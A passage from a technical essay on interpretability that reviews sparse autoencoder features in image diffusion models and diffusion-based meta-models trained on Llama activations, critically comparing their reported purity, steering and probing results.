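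The blocks seem to specialise in different aspects of the image. Features in the last downsampling block before the bottleneck mostly affect composition. In the upsampling path, one block adds local detail and the next adds colour, texture and style. Changing features at the bottleneck had only subtle effects.

For the downsampling block, GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature from the pictures that activated it, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". Surkov and colleagues then switched on one feature at a time with an empty prompt and measured how well the new picture matched the caption, using CLIP, a model that scores the similarity of pictures and text. The average score was 0.19, compared with 0.12 for random pictures, 0.21 for the pictures that had activated the feature and 0.25 for pictures generated from the caption. The typical feature in this block therefore produces roughly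 what it detects, at least when it is switched on alone with an empty prompt.

The features did less well at responding every time their concept appeared. On average, a feature was active in at least one part of 60% of the pictures generated from the 100 prompts closest to its caption, compared with 6% for random prompts. Some misses may come from poor captions or pictures that didn't follow the prompt. Others may be real failures to respond, like those that absorption causes in language models.

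Steering is more complicated in the full SDXL model because each step normally runs the denoiser twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

Suppose adding a feature shifts either output by $\delta$. Adding it to both runs shifts the guided output by $\delta$, while adding it to the prompted run alone shifts it by $w\delta$, which is 7.5 times as much at the common setting $w = 7.5$. In SDXL, the tiger texture was invisible when added to both runs, even at twice the strength. A weak steering result can therefore come from how the model combines its runs, even if the feature itself is sound.

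### The bottleneck and the layers after it

Researchers looked for interpretable structure at the bottleneck before anyone trained SAEs there. Kwon, Jeong and Uh reported in 2023 that diffusion models "already have a semantic latent space", referring to the space of the bottleneck's activations. These are hidden activations rather than latent variables, and the space can be meaningful even if its individual axes are not.

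In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram trained SAEs on the bottleneck and later layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They added noise to real photographs, ran the denoiser with an empty prompt, and averaged each layer's activations over the whole picture. To score feature purity, they computed the standard deviation of the class labels of the ten pictures that activated each feature most, then averaged it over the 1,000 features with the highest activations. A lower score means purer features.

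| Layer | Pets | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 |
| First upsampling block | 9.90 | 15.65 |
| Second upsampling block | 8.59 | 21.33 |
| Third upsampling block | 9.67 | 25.61 |

The bottleneck did best on Caltech-101, a set of varied objects such as elephants and sailing ships. The second upsampling block did best on a set of cat and dog breeds, where bottleneck features tended to group animals by their position in the picture. Kim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck holds coarse shapes and that finer distinctions appear later.

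The scores are hard to interpret, though, because class labels are arbitrary numbers. A feature split evenly between breeds 1 and 2 would score 0.5, while one split between breeds 1 and 37 would score 18. If the 37 breeds are numbered in order and equally common, random pictures have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{37^2 - 1}{12}} \approx 10.7,$$

or slightly less in a sample of ten. A score of 8.59 is not far below that. It would fit a minority of clean breed features, such as the one for Persian cats that Kim and colleagues show, among many mixed ones. The same calculation for 101 classes gives about 29, so the bottleneck's 9.35 on Caltech-101 is much stronger evidence of purity.

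The activations contained breed information. A small convolutional classifier trained on all of them identified the breed 88.6% of the time from the second upsampling block and 70.0% from the bottleneck. The classifier used the full grid of activations while the SAE had only averages, so the gap between the classifier and the single features does not all come from the SAE. Kim and colleagues' main results do not include a purity score for the raw channels, so it is unclear whether the SAE features are any purer than those channels.

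### Does a feature keep its meaning over time?

A language model processes a given text once, but a diffusion model runs the same layers at every denoising step. A feature that represents a dog's fur near the end might represent a brown patch near the start, when there is no fur yet. Purity can also vary with time. In Stable Diffusion's bottleneck, Kim and colleagues' score on Caltech-101 was 8.17 at noise level 200 (out of 1,000) and 16.65 at level 500. They trained a separate SAE for each level, so these scores don't track any single feature through denoising.

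Surkov and colleagues found some evidence that SAE features are stable across denoising steps. Their SAEs, trained only on single-step generation, still explained most of the variance when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps and when the original SDXL ran for 20. The set of active features also settled quickly and then changed little from one step to the next. But neighbouring steps process nearly the same picture, so this overlap would be expected even if a feature's meaning drifted slowly.

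SAEs can be trained across denoising steps in several ways. One can train a separate SAE for each step, but this leaves no link between a feature at step 10 and any feature at step 20. One can also train a single SAE on all steps, with or without the step number as an input. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses one dictionary of 10,240 features across four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps, with small adjustments for each block and step. Its reconstructions left 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49% for separate SAEs on the same blocks, but the comparison is uneven because the separate SAEs ran in their original single-step setting.

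Lei and Yao picked the ten features most associated with each of eight concepts and tested how stable the selection was. When they shifted the range of denoising steps used to pick the features, the overlap was 0.735, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. About 8.5 of the ten stayed the same, which suggests that a feature usually remains linked to a concept when the denoising steps change. When they changed the random seed, the overlap was only 0.525, or about seven features in ten, compared with 0.737 for the separate SAEs.

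The shared dictionary also showed that concepts' activity shifted from the downsampling block towards the bottleneck and upsampling blocks as denoising went on. A test of completeness at one block and one step could therefore miss much of a concept's activity.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, take a different approach, which they call ReSAE. They join the activations from six moments of the denoising process into one long vector, so that a feature describes a whole course of events. The difficulty is that most of an activation carries over from the previous moment. If something enters at the third moment and simply stays, it appears as (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the feature that represents it is spread over four moments. Yeung and colleagues therefore predict each activation $a_i$ linearly from the one before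 it and keep only the error:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

In the example, the prediction is that nothing changes, so the vector becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the feature records only the moment of entry. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64% of ReSAE's features had at least three-fifths of their measured effect at a single transition, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the joined activations without this correction. However, ReSAE reconstructed the original activations less accurately, explaining 47% of their variance instead of 58%.

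To test the timing, the researchers switched the prompt partway through generation, such as from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then used a linear classifier to identify the switching point from the change in feature values. It was right 45% of the time with ReSAE and 31% with the uncorrected SAE, compared with 25% for guessing. Using a separate SAE for each moment raised accuracy to 63%, because each feature then belongs to only one moment, but separate SAEs cannot follow a feature through time. When the classifier used only the five most informative features, accuracy was similar for ReSAE (40%) and the separate SAEs (42%).

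These experiments show that ReSAE features carry information about when a change happened, but not that each feature has a stable meaning. A ReSAE feature can point in a different direction at each moment, and it counts as one feature only because it has a single entry in the SAE. Yeung and colleagues say that what their features mean and cause remains an open question, and that five features are not enough to identify the kind of edit.

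### Naming a feature and finding one

Surkov and colleagues start with a feature and use captions to name it, but someone who wants to remove horses from a model's pictures starts with the concept and has to find its features. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, argues that finding features for a given concept is more useful for control. It is also a harder test, because the researcher can't settle for whichever concept a feature fits. There may be no good feature for horses, even if many other features are easy to name.

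ESSI works on Surkov and colleagues' SAE for the last downsampling block. For each concept, SDXL Turbo generates 25 pictures, and a segmentation network marks where the object is. ESSI then gives each feature $i$ the score

$$\frac{\mu_i^+}{\sum_j \mu_j^+} - \frac{\mu_i^-}{\sum_j \mu_j^-},$$

where $\mu_i^+$ is the feature's average activation on the object and $\mu_i^-$ its average on other kinds of object. The score is the difference between the feature's shares of the total activation. It rewards strength as well as exclusivity. A feature with 6% of the activation on horses and 4% elsewhere scores 0.02, while one with 0.3% on horses and none elsewhere scores 0.003, although only the second is exclusive to horses.

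Next, ESSI looks for the smallest group of top-ranked features, up to 64, that lets a probe tell object from background at least 95% as accurately as a probe on all the features. To remove the object, it multiplies the activation of each feature in the group by a factor that is normally negative, which pushes the model away from the concept instead of just silencing the feature. To insert the object into another picture, it adds the same features' decoder directions in the area where that picture's subject appears.

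Baker compared ESSI with four other selection methods on 20 kinds of object. SAeUron, an earlier method, uses the same score without masking out the background and generates images to find the best number of features. Adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing come from Gurnee and colleagues' work on language-model neurons. CASL trains a new mapping from the SAE's features to edits and uses only the top feature. For the results in the table, Baker chose the removal strength by a search on generated images and used the same value for insertion.

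| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Insertion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.827 | 0.995 | 2.64 |
| SAeUron | 0.937 | 0.983 | 2.48 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 0.694 | 0.996 | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.615 | 0.993 | 1.88 |
| CASL | 0.191 | 0.812 | 0.51 |

The first column is the share of target pictures that a classifier no longer recognised as the target, and the second is the classifier's accuracy on pictures of the other objects. The insertion ratio is the average change in the classifier's raw output for the target divided by the average change for the other 19 objects.

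Removal was highly selective for every method except CASL, which did poorly, possibly because it was designed for a different model and for facial features. Insertion was much less selective. A ratio of 2.64 means that the 19 other outputs together changed about seven times as much as the target output. Some change in the other outputs is unavoidable, because inserting a sandwich over a bear should make the picture less like a bear. The ratio also doesn't reflect the direction of change, so an edit that made the target less recognisable would still count.

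Removal and insertion results can differ widely for the same object. Baker averages the first two columns into one removal score, on which an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. ESSI's features for fish scored 0.998 on removal, but their insertion ratio was 0.81, so the edit affected the average other object more than it affected fish. The features for humans had almost no effect on removal, at 0.51, yet their insertion ratio was 2.60. One possible explanation is that a group of features can be enough to produce a human without being necessary, since later blocks and the prompt can restore what the edit removes. Each insertion ratio comes from only 19 pictures, so small differences between objects mean little.

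For waterfalls, four of the methods had identical insertion ratios (2.70) and perfect removal scores. They probably selected the same features. If so, a small, well-defined set of features in the dictionary may represent waterfalls. For most other objects, the methods' results differed, and the edits may have used dozens of features.

ESSI's main attraction is that it selects features with about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron. However, its best results also required the computationally intensive search for the right strength. With the automatic setting, which takes little computation, it removed only 67.6% of targets and its insertion ratio was 1.99.

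Lei and Yao reported more complete removal. They started with 139 pictures in which a detector found nudity. After they suppressed ten features in each block, the detector found it in only one. This is strong control, but it comes from a group of features rather than a single one, and the number of detections doesn't measure what else changed in the pictures.

### Features against the model's own neurons

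Some papers use "neuron" to mean an SAE feature. Kim and colleagues do this, as does *A Single Neuron Works*, a 2025 paper on erasing concepts that applies an SAE to text embeddings. The denoiser's ordinary neurons are separate candidates for single-concept units, and two of the studies above compared them directly with SAE features.

Each of the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied contains ten layers of 5,120 neurons. Because these neurons pass through a nonlinearity, they are a fairer baseline than the one Fereidouni and colleagues used. To measure how specific a unit was, Surkov and colleagues sampled ten images from the 5% that activated it most and used CLIP to compute their average pairwise similarity.

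| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Last downsampling block | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Bottleneck | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Upsampling, local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Upsampling, colour and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. In the downsampling block, the average SAE feature covers about 59% of the gap between these scores, and the average neuron about 25%. At the bottleneck, the figures are 41% and 31%. The SAE's advantage over neurons was therefore smallest at the bottleneck, which earlier researchers had singled out as meaningful. The measure uses only strongly activating pictures, and it may undervalue units that respond to something other than the subject. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes an SAE feature whose activating pictures share a diagonal composition but no common object or texture. The paper judges many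 SAE features to be more monosemantic than the raw layer, but it bases this on visualisations and example pictures.

Surkov and colleagues also compared how well SAE features and neurons control the image. They generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as a bunny and a pig, then transferred the units that differed most between the two from one picture to the other. For a given amount of visual change, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which often moved elsewhere instead. These edits could transfer many features at once, and copying the raw activations without an SAE was also highly effective. Neurons may also have been at a disadvantage because the block's remaining layers process a change to an early neuron before it reaches the output,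 whereas an SAE feature acts on the output directly.

Shabalin and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons in FLUX.1 Schnell, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. More than 99% of the features in their first SAEs were dead because a few dozen directions accounted for most of the variance in the activations. Rescaling the activations to even out the variance brought this below 30%. They then rated the features and neurons with an automatic interpretability test like the one for language-model features, using images instead of text. SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, but several neurons had extremely high scores. Those neurons were active on continuous image regions with a fixed meaning, and the researchers think they probably play a causal role in generation.

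The same test did not distinguish the SAEs from a method that builds its dictionary from actual activation vectors, with no trained encoder. The two scored about the same, although the second method's features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. The effect of steering with SAE features depended on the prompt. A feature for anime style changed images generated from "A cartoon" but not from "A person".

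Both studies compare SAE features with neurons mainly through averages or overall distributions, which reveal little about the best unit for a given concept. A network whose neurons are mostly unreadable could still contain an excellent one for waterfalls. Baker's procedure could be used to compare the best units directly, by selecting neurons and SAE features for the same 20 objects and scoring both on removal and insertion. Baker tested only SAE features, but acknowledges that a model's own units may be less polysemantic than people assume, in which case an SAE might not be needed.

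## Diffusion models trained on a language model's activations

A diffusion model can learn from any continuous numerical data, including a language model's activations. Luo and colleagues trained one to generate activation vectors of Llama. They call it a Generative Latent Prior (GLP), and describe it as a meta-model, or model of another network's internal states. SAEs usually learn from the same kind of vectors, but their training loss pushes them towards units that are rarely active. The GLP is trained only to remove noise, so its training doesn't require any hidden unit to track a single concept.

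### Learning to remove noise from an activation

Luo and colleagues ran Llama on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer. Each token gives one vector, which has 2,048 numbers in the 1-billion-parameter version (Llama 1B) and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version (Llama 8B). They collected one billion vectors, leaving out only the marker that opens each document, and rescaled the numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1.

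Take the vector at the last word of a sentence about a baseball player, and call its rescaled version $z_0$. Training draws a vector $\epsilon$ of standard normal noise and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the activation to the noise, with constant velocity $\epsilon - z_0$. The network $\hat{u}_\theta$ receives only $z_t$ and $t$, and it learns to predict that velocity by minimising

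$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\epsilon,t}\,\lVert \hat{u}_\theta(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0)\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the coordinates. This version of diffusion training goes by the name of flow matching.

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 2, its noise is −1 and $t = 0.5$. The mixture is 0.5 and the correct velocity is −3. An activation of −1 with noise of 2 gives the same mixture, but the correct velocity is then +3. This coordinate alone is therefore not enough to determine the velocity. If the other coordinates are typical of text about baseball, and baseball texts usually have a high value here, −3 is the better prediction. A model can thus lower its loss by learning which values occur together, which is a reason to expect some hidden units to encode concepts.

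If every coordinate has variance 1 and the network treats them all as independent normal variables, its lowest possible error at noise level $t$ is $1/\big((1-t)^2 + t^2\big)$, which averages $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ over all noise levels. A lower loss means that the network has learned further structure in the activations. The loss cannot reach zero, because at $t = 1$ the input is pure noise and holds no information about the activation, so even a perfect network would have an error of 1 there.

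To generate a new activation, the meta-model starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and moves towards $t = 0$ in small steps:

$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t' - t)\,\hat{u}_\theta(z_t, t), \qquad t' < t$$

A single step from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$ would always give the average activation. With pure noise as input, the best prediction of $\epsilon - z_0$ is $\epsilon$ itself, because the average rescaled activation is zero, so the step would subtract all the noise. Smaller steps let the early, vague predictions settle some coordinates, which makes the later predictions more specific. In the Llama 8B meta-model, samples looked much like real activations after about 20 steps, at least in a plot of the two directions with the most variance.

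### From gated blocks to meta-neurons

The network is a stack of blocks copied from the feedforward layers of Llama 3. It has no attention layers, since it handles one token's vector at a time. Each block computes two linear readings of its input $z$ for every hidden unit and multiplies them, after passing one of them through a nonlinearity:

$$\phi_i(z) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w^1_i \cdot z)\,(w^2_i \cdot z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

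A meta-neuron is one such unit, and $\phi_i$ is its value. The first factor is the gate. If $w^1_i \cdot z = 4$ and $w^2_i \cdot z = 3$, the meta-neuron's value is 11.8. If $w^1_i \cdot z$ is −4 instead, the value is only −0.2, so the gate nearly shuts the unit off. Each unit also has an output vector, like the gated neurons in language models described in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). The block multiplies each output vector by its unit's value and adds the results to the running vector that passes through the stack.

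Each block multiplies the gate's input by numbers that depend on the noise level $t$, a step the formula above leaves out. The running vector is twice as long as the host's activation, and each block has twice as many meta-neurons as that vector has coordinates. This gives 8,192 meta-neurons per block for Llama 1B and 16,384 for Llama 8B. With 24 and six blocks respectively, the meta-models have 196,608 and 98,304 meta-neurons in total.

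Reading the meta-neurons takes a single pass with no generation. The experimenter rescales the baseball vector as before, adds fresh noise because the network has learned to process noisy inputs, and runs the result through the blocks, recording every $\phi_i$. The noise level is adjustable. Luo and colleagues used $t = 0.1$, which keeps 90% of the activation's strength, for comparisons with other units. To study how the units change with the size of the meta-model, they used $t = 0.5$, which gave the clearest trend. They suspect that noisier inputs separate good models from bad ones because they require more of the model.

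A full description of a meta-neuron must therefore include the noise level. Similarly, a unit in an image diffusion model may behave differently at different denoising steps. The meta-neuron's value also varies slightly between readings of the same activation with different noise.

The meta-neuron that best detects baseball players is number 769 in the first block. Its input has passed through very little of the network, so its value is close to a product of two linear functions of Llama's activation. Depth therefore contributes little to this unit, although Luo and colleagues describe the meta-model as a deep, nonlinear encoder.

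### What the gate does for single concepts

The gate gives the meta-neurons a privileged basis because SiLU acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units, or multiplying $w^2_i$ by a number and dividing that unit's output vector by the same number, leaves the block's output unchanged, but neither change mixes one unit with another. So asking what meta-neuron 769 responds to makes sense in a way that asking the same about coordinate 769 of Llama's residual stream does not.

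The Llama 8B meta-model also has 24 meta-neurons for every coordinate of the activation, and the Llama 1B meta-model has 96. If Llama stores concepts in superposition, this extra width could give more of them their own unit. But Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* calls superposition an intuition with relatively little evidence outside toy models, though the company counts the success of SAEs as some support.

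*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) suggests that gated units in small networks can specialise without a sparsity penalty. The inputs come from several clusters, each with its own direction that predicts the correct output. The networks learned both the clusters and their directions, and needed fewer examples with gated units than with ordinary ones. In a gated unit, one factor can detect the cluster while the other measures the input along that cluster's direction. But the data were synthetic, and real activations may not fall into such clusters.

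None of this guarantees that a unit will represent a single concept. Llama's own neurons have the same kind of gate, and most neurons in language models seem to be hard to interpret. If the meta-model's units are cleaner than Llama's, training may explain part of the difference. In the earlier example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, next-word prediction favoured a neuron that fires for two of them. The meta-model minimises squared error instead. If the four concepts call for outputs of length one at right angles to each other, and the neuron fires for one concept, the network predicts the average of the other three when the neuron is off. The average error is then $\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.5$. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the error is 0.5 in every case. Squared error therefore favours neither polysemantic nor monosemantic units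 in this example.

Gated units can also hide a second concept in a way that SAE features with a ReLU cannot, because their values can be strongly negative. For example, a meta-neuron with the value 11.8 on baseball, −11.8 on chess and about 0 on everything else would have an AUC of 1.0 for baseball, even if half the negative examples were about chess. Its most activating texts would all be about baseball, and the chess would appear only among its lowest values. The published examples for meta-neurons are the three texts that activate each one most, so they cannot rule this out.

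### How well the meta-model fits

Nobody can judge a generated activation by eye as one would a generated picture, so Luo and colleagues compared whole distributions. The Fréchet distance, which also underlies the score for repaired GAN pictures, compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of real and generated vectors:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

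They used 50,000 vectors of each kind and 1,000 denoising steps per sample. Even two sets of real activations differ slightly by chance, which sets a lower limit on the score.

| Host model | Lower limit | Meta-model samples | SAE reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The Llama 1B figure is for the largest of four meta-models, with 3.3 billion parameters. The smallest, with 0.5 billion, scored 0.68. On Llama 8B, the meta-model has a modest advantage over the SAE, and its distance, measured from the lower limit, is about three-quarters of the SAE's. Luo and colleagues note that the SAE had an easier task because it started from real activations, while the meta-model started from noise. However, the SAE's outputs lack any variation it fails to reproduce, which worsens its score.

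I would not read much into the Fréchet distance, because it depends only on means and covariances. Samples from a normal distribution fitted to the training activations would score close to the lower limit. A high distance can indicate a bad meta-model, but a low one doesn't show that the meta-model has learned anything beyond linear correlations. The plots of the top two directions don't help much either, because SAE reconstructions also look realistic in them.

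Luo and colleagues also tested the copies in Llama itself, by substituting them for its real activations and measuring how much its next-token loss increased. To make a copy with the meta-model, they mixed the real activation with noise at $t = 0.5$ and denoised it in 20 steps. These copies added 0.051 to Llama 8B's loss, compared with 0.198 for an SAE's copies. Llama's typical probability for the correct next token therefore fell by about 5% with the meta-model and 18% with the SAE. Both also worked on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B, with added losses of 0.086 and 0.222, although neither had trained on its activations.

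This is stronger evidence that the meta-model's outputs are realistic than that it reconstructs activations better than an SAE. Llama can continue computing with the outputs, but the reconstruction score depends on how much noise is added, and an equal mix of activation and noise preserves more information than it seems to. A rescaled Llama 8B activation has a length of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, while the noise has a typical size of only 1 along any one direction. A concept that makes up 1% of the activation's squared length has a length of 6.4, so it is still clearly detectable in the equal mix. An SAE has to represent the same vector with a few dictionary entries, which is a different and probably stricter limit.

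The loss also fell predictably as Luo and colleagues spent more computation on training. They estimated the computation as $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, for $N$ parameters and $D$ training vectors, and fitted the best losses on Llama 1B with

$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}.$$

For the largest meta-model, $C$ is about $2 \times 10^{19}$ and the formula gives a loss of 0.76, well below the 1.57 that a network can reach if it treats the coordinates as independent. The gap to the floor of 0.52 halves with every 60-fold increase in computation. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU, so halving the gap again would take about eleven months on the same machine. Steering and concept detection scores improved along with the loss. The rate may be specific to Llama, since *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) reports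 an exponent of only 0.056.

### Is the method free of structural assumptions?

Luo and colleagues present the meta-model as a way to find structure in activations without the strong assumptions of earlier methods. Their summary for a general audience makes the broader claim that the tool works "without such assumptions". This is fair if it refers only to the training objective. An SAE must represent each activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, so if Llama stores a concept as a curve or a loop, the SAE has to break it into pieces. Flow matching doesn't require this and works with any network that takes in a vector and a noise level and returns a vector.

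The practical method still involves choices about structure. Luo and colleagues modelled each token separately, so the meta-model can represent information that spans several tokens only if Llama has already written it into one vector. They modelled one layer. A version trained on all 16 layers of Llama 1B fitted the middle layer less closely, with a Fréchet distance of 0.66 instead of 0.55. They also found that the network had to be much wider than the activation to generate good samples.

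These choices matter more for the meta-neurons than for the generated samples. The loss depends only on the velocity that the network outputs, and networks with very different hidden units can output the same velocity. The VAE had the same problem, because many codes fit the same pictures equally well. Here, the gated block and the solution that training reaches from its random start determine which units the network has. An assumption about the units is therefore built into the architecture instead of the loss. Luo and colleagues did not report whether a meta-model trained from a different random start would have the same meta-neurons.

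In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied flow matching to activations with a quite different design from Luo and colleagues' model. The UniSteer network is a transformer that also receives the layer, the token's position and a written description of the desired behaviour, such as "Be helpful". It was trained on about 270,000 labelled examples, whereas Luo and colleagues used no labels. Two models that differ this much could both fit the same activations well without sharing any internal structure.

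### Correcting steered activations

A large steering vector can push an activation off-manifold, meaning outside the region where activations from real text lie. The model's output then often becomes repetitive or stops making sense.

SAE edits to image models have this problem too. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined four methods that remove a concept by multiplying its features by a negative number, as ESSI does. At typical strengths, 45% to 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the method.

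Luo and colleagues use the meta-model to repair the activation before Llama continues:

1. Add the steering vector to Llama's activation.
2. Rescale the result and mix it with noise at $t = 0.5$.
3. Denoise it in 20 steps, undo the rescaling and put it back into Llama.

When the meta-model starts from more noise, it can change the activation more and preserves less of the edit. Training does not guarantee that the intended concept will survive, so this needed testing.

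The test on SAE features used 500 random features from a published SAE for Llama 8B, steering the model along each feature's decoder direction as it answered five instructions. The steering vectors were 0.2 to 2 times as long as an average activation. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched the feature's published description. With the correction, answers matched the description better at the same level of fluency.

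The result implies that SAE steering fails partly because it pushes activations off the manifold. Making the activations more realistic helped, which it should not have done if the only problem were that a feature's encoder and decoder had learned different concepts. It is unclear how much of the failure this explains, and the test did not include a repair that needs less compute, such as shrinking the steered vector back to its original length.

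Corrected answers could still be poor. In one published comparison, the fluency grades were 0.56 out of 2 without the correction and 0.65 with it. The feature represented changes in data or statistics, and the instruction was to give tips on visiting Okinawa. The corrected answer discussed temperature differences at length, which matched the feature, but it gave no tips. Unlike AxBench, this test did not grade whether an answer followed the instruction.

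The correction also helped with vectors for persona traits, such as flattery, and for positive or negative sentiment. In the sentiment test, Luo and colleagues used a sentiment classifier and Llama's measure of how likely the text was instead of a language-model judge, and the correction still gave a better trade-off. On Llama 1B, the correction was most useful when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation.

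All these results use the whole meta-model as a prior, meaning a model of which activations are realistic. The correction depends only on the velocity that the network outputs, so it would work equally well if every concept were spread over thousands of hidden units. Luo and colleagues did not select individual meta-neurons or change their values. Testing whether the baseball meta-neuron controls anything would require raising it during the denoising steps, putting the resulting activation back into Llama, and checking that the text turned to baseball and otherwise stayed the same.

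## Diffusion-model units compared with sparse autoencoder features in Llama

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues measured how well the best single unit of the meta-model, or meta-neuron, predicts each of a long list of labelled concepts. They scored SAE features, Llama's own neurons and the coordinates of its residual stream in the same way. Meta-neurons had the highest average score and SAE features the lowest.

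### The probing procedure

The tasks were the 113 yes-or-no questions that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to test SAE probes. Some are about which sport an athlete plays or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Others are harder, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence contradicts another. Each test set has at least 100 examples, with an average of 1,945.

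Luo and colleagues scored each kind of unit with their 1-D probes, using only the unit's value at the last token of the prompt. For each task, the candidates were the 512 units whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples. They picked the best candidate on validation data and reported its AUC on test data.

The score for each kind of unit is the average of these test results over the 113 tasks. It therefore describes the best unit for each concept, so a method could score well even if nearly all its units were unreadable.

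Llama has processed the whole prompt by the last token, so the activation there can hold information about all of it. In the sports tasks, the prompt is just a name, such as "Jimmy Butler", so the task depends on what Llama has learned about that person.

Keeping only 512 candidates could exclude a good unit, because a unit with small values can separate the classes well even when its averages for the classes differ little. To check this, Luo and colleagues probed every neuron and every residual-stream coordinate, and the average scores were the same to two decimal places. They reported no such check for SAE features or meta-neurons, where the shortlist is a much smaller share. On Llama 8B, 512 is 0.4% of the SAE features and 0.5% of the meta-neurons, compared with 12.5% of the coordinates and 3.6% of the neurons.

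### One unit per concept

The table gives the average AUC of the best single unit, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The meta-neuron scores are for a noise level of $t = 0.1$.

| Unit | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 0.77 (0.74–0.80) | 0.77 (0.74–0.79) |
| Llama neuron | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.85) |
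| Meta-neuron | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) | 0.87 (0.84–0.89) |

On Llama 8B, the best meta-neuron ranks a random positive example below a random negative one about 13% of the time, compared with 18% for the best neuron and 24% for the best SAE feature.

Llama's own neurons score higher than SAE features in both the 1B and 8B models, so the meta-model accounts for only part of the meta-neurons' lead. On Llama 8B, meta-neurons lead SAE features by 0.11, and Llama's neurons lead them by 0.06 without any extra training. On Llama 1B, the leads are 0.14 and 0.09. Luo and colleagues take the neurons' score as a sign that Llama separates some concepts into units by itself.

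This result need not conflict with those from image diffusion models, where SAE features looked more specific than neurons. It concerns the best unit for each task, while the diffusion results were mainly about the average unit.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, yet its best coordinate scores 0.77, so a score in the high 0.70s is weak evidence that a unit isolates anything. Against a baseline of 0.77 rather than chance, the best neuron on Llama 8B gains 0.05 and the best meta-neuron gains 0.10.

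The intervals for neurons and meta-neurons overlap slightly on both hosts. This doesn't mean that the difference is down to chance, because every method faced the same tasks. If the intervals come from resampling the tasks, a margin of 0.025 on an average of 113 implies that scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{0.025}{1.96}\times\sqrt{113} \approx 0.14.$$

Much of this variation probably arises because some tasks are easier than others for all the methods. Comparing the methods task by task would remove that part, but the published results include only averages. The intervals also leave out variation between random seeds, since each host's figure comes from one trained meta-model. In VAEs, the seed explained a large share of the differences in disentanglement.

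Luo and colleagues also point out that the Llama 1B meta-neurons scored higher (0.84) than the best of Llama 8B's own units (0.82). They suggest that a meta-model could be an alternative to a larger language model for getting readable units. The reduction in model size is smaller than the comparison between 1B and 8B implies, because this meta-model has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as Llama 1B.

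### All the units together

The meta-model loses its advantage with dense probes, which use every unit at once. The table gives the dense probes' average AUC and how much lower the best single unit scores.

| Units | Llama 1B, dense | Shortfall of best unit | Llama 8B, dense | Shortfall of best unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) | 0.15 | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.14 |
| Residual-stream coordinates | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.15 | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) | 0.17 |
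| Llama neurons | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) | 0.14 | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) | 0.12 |
| Meta-neurons | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.08 | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) | 0.07 |

The meta-model's only inputs are Llama's activation and noise, so it cannot add information about the text that the activation doesn't contain. Its dense score was no higher than that of the raw activations, which suggests that it didn't make the information easier for a linear classifier to use either. It did change how much of the information a single unit carries.

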